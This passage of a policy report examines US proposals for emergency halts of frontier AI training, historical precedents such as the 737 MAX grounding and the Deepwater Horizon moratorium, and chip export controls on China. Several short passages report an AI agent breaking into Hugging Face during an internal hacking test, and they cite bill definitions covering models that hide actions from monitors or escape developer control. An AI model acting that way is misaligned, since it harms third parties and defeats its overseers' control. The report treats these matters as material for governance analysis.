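House members introduced two bills on 23 July 2026. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a third text among lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

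| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| What the order can stop | Development, release and internal use | Running the model and access to it | Release or use |
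| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None | Not reported |
| When a court reviews it | After a final order | On a petition filed within 60 days | Before any order |

Only the FRONTIER Act expressly covers training. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

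The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding each time. The two orders together could stop a run for 135 days before the first renewal, nearly as long as a run of Grok 4's size would take on 100,000 H100s.

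Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison. An order also covers modified versions of the banned model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights, but the developer could move its chips to an unrelated model. Each order has to name a developer and a model, so an official couldn't use this power to slow the whole field.

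The bill's definitions also leave a gap, because a frontier model is one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A run of Grok 4's size on 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach that figure, and until then the developer could argue that no frontier model exists. The government could answer that the bill also applies to companies that have "initiated the training" of such a model. The government's reading is probably better, but a clearer definition would avoid the argument.

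The Kill Switch Act would do much less to restrict training. It covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, that the operator offers to others, and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The secretary could order the company to stop running such a system, cut off its users or shut it down. The bill allows any action "proportionate" to the incident, which might include halting further training of a model already on sale. The bill would not cover a new model that the company has never offered to anyone.

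That gap matters because of the incident that preceded the bill. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased model and that the break-in happened during an internal test of hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes "structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties. The secretary might argue that the test ended when the agent reached another company's computers, but the second limit would still be a problem for the unreleased model.

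Anthropic's draft bill uses nearly the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a judge in Washington, DC, to block the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), no other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

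A court can act fairly quickly. In California, Anthropic waited 17 days for an emergency ruling against the Pentagon. If Commerce's request took as long, it would still meet the test of a decision within weeks, but the government would have to win the case before anything stopped.

### The Sanders and Casar ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for reviewing models. Congress would impose the pause itself, without requiring an incident or a finding about a particular model. Setting up the regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency, could easily take years, and the pause would last at least that long.

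This proposal would slow training more than any of the others, but its definition of superintelligence is the hardest to apply. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. A developer could read that as a distant goal, while a regulator could reasonably apply it to models already on sale.

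### Where the proposals stand

No proposal has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Sanders and Casar announced their bill as "forthcoming" on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), although MeriTalk reported that it was introduced that day.

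Lieu wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. If the bill lapses, he could try again in the next Congress with more influence, because House Democrats, who will hold the majority, elected him caucus chair on 18 November.

The main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act is how it treats state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text by the end of the month.

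Senators are negotiating separately. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called those talks the most likely route to a law this year but expected them to be difficult. Some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than the negotiators have proposed.

### Vague triggers and the risk of abuse

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it is dangerously unclear who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bills' texts give this objection some support. The Kill Switch Act names the official and the actions, but it defines the incidents that justify them very broadly. One kind of covered incident requires ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Others require no harm, such as a system hiding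 an action from a monitoring mechanism or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Current models sometimes do such things in minor ways, so a secretary who wanted to act against a company could probably find an incident that qualifies.

The FRONTIER Act has a much higher threshold, but it doesn't specify how soon a risk must materialise to count as "impending". It also leaves the first judgement to a political appointee. A lecture published by LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that AI crises will expand presidential emergency powers because courts tend to defer to the executive in emergencies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a developer might worry about such an expansion.

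The sponsors' answer is to limit the power through procedure. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to explain each order, say what would end it and send it to Congress within three days. At the hearing, the government would have to show that the evidence supports the order. A second provisional order against the same activity would need materially different facts. Section 8 of the bill would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an improvised letter on those grounds would be unenforceable.

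That is an improvement on the June order. After that order, LawAI published a commentary praising the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act as the first serious attempt to handle such risks in a transparent and legally sound way. But the commentary called for stronger federal powers and less interference with state law.

Anthropic's draft bill addresses the fear of abuse by having a judge decide whether to block a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this makes a dangerous model too hard to stop. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the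 harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder to get a court order restricting frontier development, because it would also block state action on catastrophic risk.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him saying that some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, were too new to include. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz thinks Cimino's reply misses the main problem, because lawmakers may treat a draft from Anthropic as the starting point for a compromise.

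The FRONTIER Act's weakest safeguard is court review, because it can be delayed. A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, unless the developer argues that the Act itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A claim that a particular order punished a company for its opinions, like the one Anthropic won in California, might have to wait up to 45 days. If the provisional order lapsed without a final order, the developer might never get a ruling. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order in its first week while it stays in force, which would protect developers without slowing an emergency shutdown.

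## How quickly governments have halted other technologies

No government is known to have ordered a frontier developer to stop training, so the best evidence on how quickly one could do so comes from other industries. Five well-known halts are mixed evidence that a government can stop a technology within weeks. Three followed accidents and took between three days and a little over five weeks. The other two restricted biological research and took months.

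### Halts after accidents

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Three days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and airlines, grounded the model. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relied on a statute that lets the agency's head issue orders that take effect immediately in an emergency. Planes already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate to operate.

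The FAA acted before it knew what had caused the crash, because wreckage and satellite data suggested "the possibility of a shared cause" with the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, which had killed 189 people.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the plane's second fatal crash, but 135 days after the first, the Lion Air crash. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix to the plane's flight-control software, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House Transportation Committee found that the agency let the plane keep flying anyway. As late as 12 March 2019, according to the FAA (2021), its acting head said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The order came the next day and met very little resistance. At least 42 other countries had already grounded the plane, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds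 737 MAX*, and the Associated Press quoted Boeing saying that it had itself recommended suspending the global fleet of 371 planes.

The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA approved design changes and new pilot training. It barred airlines from flying the plane but left Boeing free to keep building it, which Boeing did until January 2020. The June 2026 order likewise didn't stop Anthropic from developing new models.

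Germany acted almost as fast after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan on 11 March 2011. On 18 March the state of Hesse, carrying out a decision by Chancellor Angela Merkel's government, ordered the energy company RWE to close its two Biblis reactors for three months. Five other reactors stopped, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*, so the moratorium covered seven of the country's 17. State ministries could issue these orders because they already supervised the plants under federal nuclear law. Parliament made the closures permanent that summer.

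Hesse's higher administrative court ruled in 2013 that the Biblis shutdown order was unlawful, and Germany's highest administrative court upheld the ruling in January 2014. According to Industrial Info Resources, one reason was that the state hadn't given RWE enough time to respond. By then the reactors had been closed for almost three years, and the 2011 law kept them closed despite the ruling.

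The remaining disputes were about money. Another operator, EnBW, lost its claim for damages from the moratorium because it hadn't immediately sought an injunction, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016). The operators did better against the permanent phase-out. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but found that parts violated property rights. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.4 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*. So a legally defective order can still achieve its purpose if the legislature acts before the courts do. A developer that received such an order would be wise to challenge it in court the same week.

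The American moratorium on deepwater drilling had more trouble in court. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a spill that lasted almost three months. The Interior Department froze applications for new offshore drilling permits in early May. On 28 May, 38 days after the explosion, it suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. It acted under the law on offshore leases, which allows it to suspend operations that threaten serious harm. Wells already producing oil could continue.

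Companies that served the rigs sued on 7 June, and Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June. In his *Order and Reasons* (2010), he found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily because it hadn't explained why one rig's failure made the other 33 wells dangerous, or considered suspending rigs individually until they met new safety rules. Its report to the president also implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, though several of them publicly opposed it.

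However, drilling doesn't seem to have resumed. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013) reports that an Interior official told companies six days after the injunction that a second moratorium was coming. One executive took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. The second moratorium came on 12 July, with the same scope and a much longer justification. Southwick, writing for the appeals court, later held that the Interior Department hadn't violated the injunction by issuing the second moratorium. The department lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early, and required operators to show that they could get equipment to contain a blowout promptly.

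A frontier developer would probably have made more use of the 20 days between the injunction and the second order. Restarting a deepwater rig is slow and expensive, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. Twenty days is about a seventh of the time a training run of Grok 4's size would take on 100,000 H100s. An agency that loses in court would therefore need a replacement order ready within days.

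### Halts in biological research

Scientists, not a government, called for the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and at a conference in June 1973 some of them asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. Thirteen months later, on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

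Nobody had been hurt by recombinant DNA research, and the scientists who raised concerns about it acknowledged that the danger was only potential. They had no legal power over their colleagues, but the field was small enough for much of its leadership to meet in one room. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should proceed under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued those guidelines in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

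The US government ordered the 2014 pause on virus research, but only as a funder. That June, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that some of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and other safety lapses at federal laboratories came to light over the summer. On 17 October, about four months after the anthrax disclosure, the White House and the health department stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread.

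The U.S. government suspended risky disease research without a new law, because agencies can decide which research to fund. But Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the government asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. It would have even less influence over frontier AI developers, which get most of their money from customers and private investors.

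The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish the process in 2015, but they did not finish until December 2017.

| Halt | Time from trigger | Who imposed it, and how | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days (135 from the first crash) | FAA, by emergency order | 20 months | Design changes and pilot training |
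| German reactors, 2011 | 7 days | State ministries, under nuclear law | 3 months, then permanent | Nothing; the reactors never restarted |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | 38 days | Interior Department, under offshore leasing law | 4½ months, with an injunction for 20 days | New safety requirements |
| Virus research, 2014 | About 4 months | White House and health department, through grants | 38 months | A new review policy |
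| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | About 13 months | Scientists, by voluntary agreement | 7 months | Agreement on safety guidelines |

### What the fast halts had in common

In all three fast cases, the companies already needed permission to operate, and a regulator already had the power to suspend that permission. The regulator could act on a suspicion of danger and investigate afterwards. Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model in the United States or the European Union. The Commerce Department could act within days in June 2026 only because it treated access to a model as an export. The FRONTIER Act would give the department a power much closer to the FAA's emergency power, covering training as well as use.

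All three also followed a disaster that everyone could see. AI has had nothing comparable. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress responded with a bill. Governments would find it even harder to act on a frightening result during training, because the developer might be the only one who knew about it. The German case suggests that the disaster needn't happen in the same country or involve the same design. Biblis used pressurised-water reactors, while Fukushima's were boiling-water reactors.

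The small number of companies involved would make frontier AI easier to halt. Three American airlines flew the 737 MAX, and four companies ran Germany's reactors. The drilling moratorium affected more firms, but the Interior Department could write individually to the operators of all 33 wells. To stop the largest training runs in the United States, an official would need to contact perhaps five developers and the companies that own their data centres.

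Governments can halt a technology quickly without first setting a clear condition for restarting it. The FAA's order applied until the agency decided that the emergency was over, and the list of required changes came much later. A clear condition matters more for how a halt ends. Boeing rewrote the faulty software, and the FAA then checked it in flight tests that took three days. No generally accepted test exists for whether it is safe to continue training an AI model. Without one, an AI halt could easily drag on as the virus pause did, or end early in exchange for promises that are hard to check.

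The fast halts were also narrower than a general stop to frontier training would be. Airlines could fly other planes, and Germany's nuclear moratorium did not cover ten of its reactors. China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a better precedent for closing a whole industry that runs on specialised chips. A training halt would leave existing models available, though, so most customers would notice little at first. In that respect it would resemble the drilling moratorium, which let existing wells keep pumping, more than the grounding, which left airlines short of planes the same day.

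### When regulators refused

These five cases are famous because the halts happened, so they show that a fast halt is possible but not how likely one is after an accident. Estimating that likelihood would require starting with a list of accidents and counting how often governments stopped the technology.

After the Fukushima accident, American regulators faced the same question as Germany's and answered it differently. In April 2011, campaigners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suspend reactor licensing decisions while it studied the accident. The commission refused on 9 September (NRC 2015). The campaign group Beyond Nuclear also asked it to suspend American reactors with the same containment design as the first three units at Fukushima. The commission did not reject this request until January 2015, when 22 of those reactors were still running, according to NucNet's *NRC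 Rejects Petition To Have Fukushima-Type Reactors Shut Down* (2015).

The NRC argued that it was already making plants adopt the lessons of the accident. Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear called the changes "inadequate half measures", Common Dreams (2015) reported. The commission had a licensing regime, a limited number of operators and a very visible accident to respond to, and its reactors resembled Fukushima's more closely than Biblis did. Those features evidently aren't enough to bring about a halt without political pressure. The German government, DW noted, was reacting to widespread anti-nuclear protests.

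The 737 MAX belongs partly in this group. The FAA could have used its emergency power at any time after the Lion Air crash, but it waited until a second crash. If Congress gave an AI regulator the same power, the regulator might also wait.

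## Export controls on AI chips

The fast halts in other industries all relied on a permission that a regulator could suspend. American law requires such a permission for the best AI chips, but only to export them. The Commerce Department introduced the rule in October 2022, mainly to hold back China, and has tightened and loosened it several times since.

### How the controls work

An exporter needs a licence for any chip above a performance threshold. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The general threshold is 4,800, and a lower one applies to small chips with high performance for their size.

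BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers the export rules, decides on each licence application. For some destinations it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will almost always refuse. For others it reviews each case on its merits. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including Huawei and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. Exporters need a licence to send these organisations any goods covered by American export law, including even the weakest chips.

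Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods that leave the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to foreign-made items if their design or production depends on certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's AI chips meet that test. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that scope when it last rewrote the rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

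### Rationing chips inside the United States

Export law covers shipments out of the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. It doesn't cover domestic sales, such as a sale by Nvidia to a data centre in Indiana. American developers have most of their compute in the United States and need licences only for chips they put in certain other countries, such as the Gulf states.

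The controls may even help American developers, because chip factories can't meet demand and a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another buyer. When Nvidia stopped selling to China in November 2026, its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that orders for newer chips would keep total revenue from falling, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter that wants to sell to China to certify that the sale won't delay any order from an American customer.

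The government would need a different law to ration chips at home. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act comes closest, but it has the legal problems described earlier. A less obvious option is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power covers import fees as well as quotas. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), President Trump used the section in January 2026 to put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, with the same performance thresholds as that month's export rule. He exempted chips for American data centres.

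Removing that exemption would do little. A 25% tariff on all the computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus would add $1.4 billion, or about 17%, to an $8.2 billion project, and frontier developers would probably pay it. An import quota could do much more. Stopping all imports would hold back the American stock of chips about as fast as the worldwide delivery stop calculated earlier, apart from chips made in American factories.

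Presidents normally justify using Section 232 by arguing that the country depends too much on foreign goods and should make more of its own. Using it to leave American companies with fewer chips would serve almost the opposite purpose, and a court might question the justification.

### How quickly the rules have worked

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly. Nvidia followed it with the H800, a similar version of the H100.

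Commerce dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023, which brought both chips under export controls. By then Chinese companies had been able to stock up for almost a year. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that four of them had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, although $4 billion was for delivery in 2024, after the new rule took effect. The chips that had already arrived stayed in use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

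Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay within the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is about 15% of the H100's, but its fast memory makes it good at inference. On 9 April 2025, 11 weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too. Shipments stopped at once. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supply commitments, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

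The stop lasted about three months. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. Even if the stop had cut off all of China's new chips, and China's stock had been growing as fast as the world's does now, the stock would have been only about a fifth smaller. The H20 was one of several chips and was mostly useful for inference, so the stop probably had very little effect on training.

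The controls loosened further in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with the H100's computing speed and better memory, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. BIS issued the rule 38 days later without public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. The rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It capped sales of each chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

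Permission to sell did not quickly lead to deliveries. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information. But China's government was refusing most deliveries. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited by Technopolis News, thinks it would rather build demand for Chinese chips.

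Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Nvidia itself decided to stop, days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. The government still allows the sales, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that no further restrictions on older chips were needed.

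### Rented data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The Senate hadn't passed the House's January bill on remote access.

BIS acted without the bill by restricting chip exports instead of rentals. Under its rule of 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, which at 40% of their peak speed would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

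The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and a new control on model weights. The Trump administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

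Unlike the earlier chip rules, this one covers some chips that are already installed. Owners of chips already abroad need a licence to start renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat will work best on operators that want more American chips, because an operator that has finished expanding could keep its Chinese customers and take the risk.

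The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked, so a developer could also avoid the rule by renting less than the threshold at each of many separate sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of past rentals open to challenge.

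Rented compute may be nearly as important to Chinese developers as the chips in China. Jefferies, an investment bank, forecasts that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. $44 billion would buy about 660,000 processors, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, at about $67,000 per processor, the cost of computing equipment on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. Some of the lost sales would be to customers unconnected to China, so this estimate is at the high end of what Chinese developers would lose.

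| Decision | Time to decision | Time to effect | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thresholds, October 2022 | No single trigger | Over a year for training | Redesigned chips, about a month later |
| Tighter thresholds, October 2023 | 11 months from the A800 | Over a year for training | Stockpiles and the H20 |
| H20 stop, April 2025 | 11 weeks from DeepSeek's R1 | Immediate for deliveries, probably none for training | Reversal after three months |
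| H200 sales allowed, January 2026 | 38 days from the announcement | Over six months for large deliveries | Beijing's refusals, then Nvidia's halt |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Days from Huang's resignation, ten months from the House vote | Immediate for new chips, up to 90 days for existing rentals | Too early to tell |

In each case, Commerce could issue a binding order quickly once it had decided what it wanted. Most of the delay came earlier, while officials worked out what the previous rule had missed, or later, while developers used the chips they already had.

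### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody records these shipments. Individual cases suggest the total is substantial. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At the campus price, that sum would buy about 37,000 current processors, equivalent to more than 90,000 H100s.

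Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had got Nvidia's advanced chips into China. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) explains that Nvidia sells chips to computer companies that build them into finished machines, so a server can change hands several times after Nvidia has been paid.

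The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. In November 2026, Bessent still complained that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

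More inspectors would help, but they would mostly be looking for chips that have already been sold and distributed. Barnett considers these much harder to track than new production, which comes from a few plants.

### How much compute China has

The best recent evidence comes from a single Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026) studied for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips the buildings held, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale.

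Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger campus in China has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%. Epoch AI found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. It projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is slow growth by industry standards.

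National figures show a smaller gap than a comparison of the largest sites, which leaves out any medium-sized ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in its dataset and China 15%. Epoch AI more recently put China's share of the compute added since 2022 at about 10%, which would be roughly 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 equal only about 690,000 H100s. Most of the rest probably came from other Chinese chips and from Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies bought legally before each rule or smuggled in afterwards.

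China has plenty of buildings and electricity for data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there and 56 in the United States. China has more than 40% of the American capacity for all kinds of computing but a much smaller fraction of American AI compute. The obvious explanation is a shortage of good chips.

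### Whether the controls help China's chip industry

Supporters of the controls argue that China can't make up the shortage. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

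Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how Huawei has adapted by linking many weaker chips into tightly connected systems. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips. But Z.ai has switched on only part of the site, and Cottier and Bye's search suggests that this part can't yet be much larger than Horinger.

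Both sides of the debate have commercial interests. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and Anthropic, which has argued for tighter controls, competes with Chinese developers. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the first controls. Beijing's refusal of H200s is better evidence, since it suggests that China would now favour its own chipmakers even if the United States lifted the controls. The controls may well have strengthened that preference, but removing them wouldn't necessarily undo it.

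The critics' argument matters less over months, because a cut in deliveries starts to reduce growth immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power.

The controls have had less effect on Chinese models than on Chinese hardware. Anthropic estimates that the best American systems are "at least several months" ahead, and attributes the small gap to Chinese developers' talent, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. A government that wanted to slow Chinese training in 2027 would therefore gain more from enforcing the November rule in Malaysia and Singapore than from lowering the performance threshold again.

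## Lithography machines, chip factories and memory

Controls on finished chips determine who can buy them. To reduce the supply for everyone, including American developers, a government would have to act on the companies that make the chips, the memory mounted beside them or the machines that print them. There are so few of these companies that campaigners for a pause in AI development often start with them.

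### Why so few companies make these things

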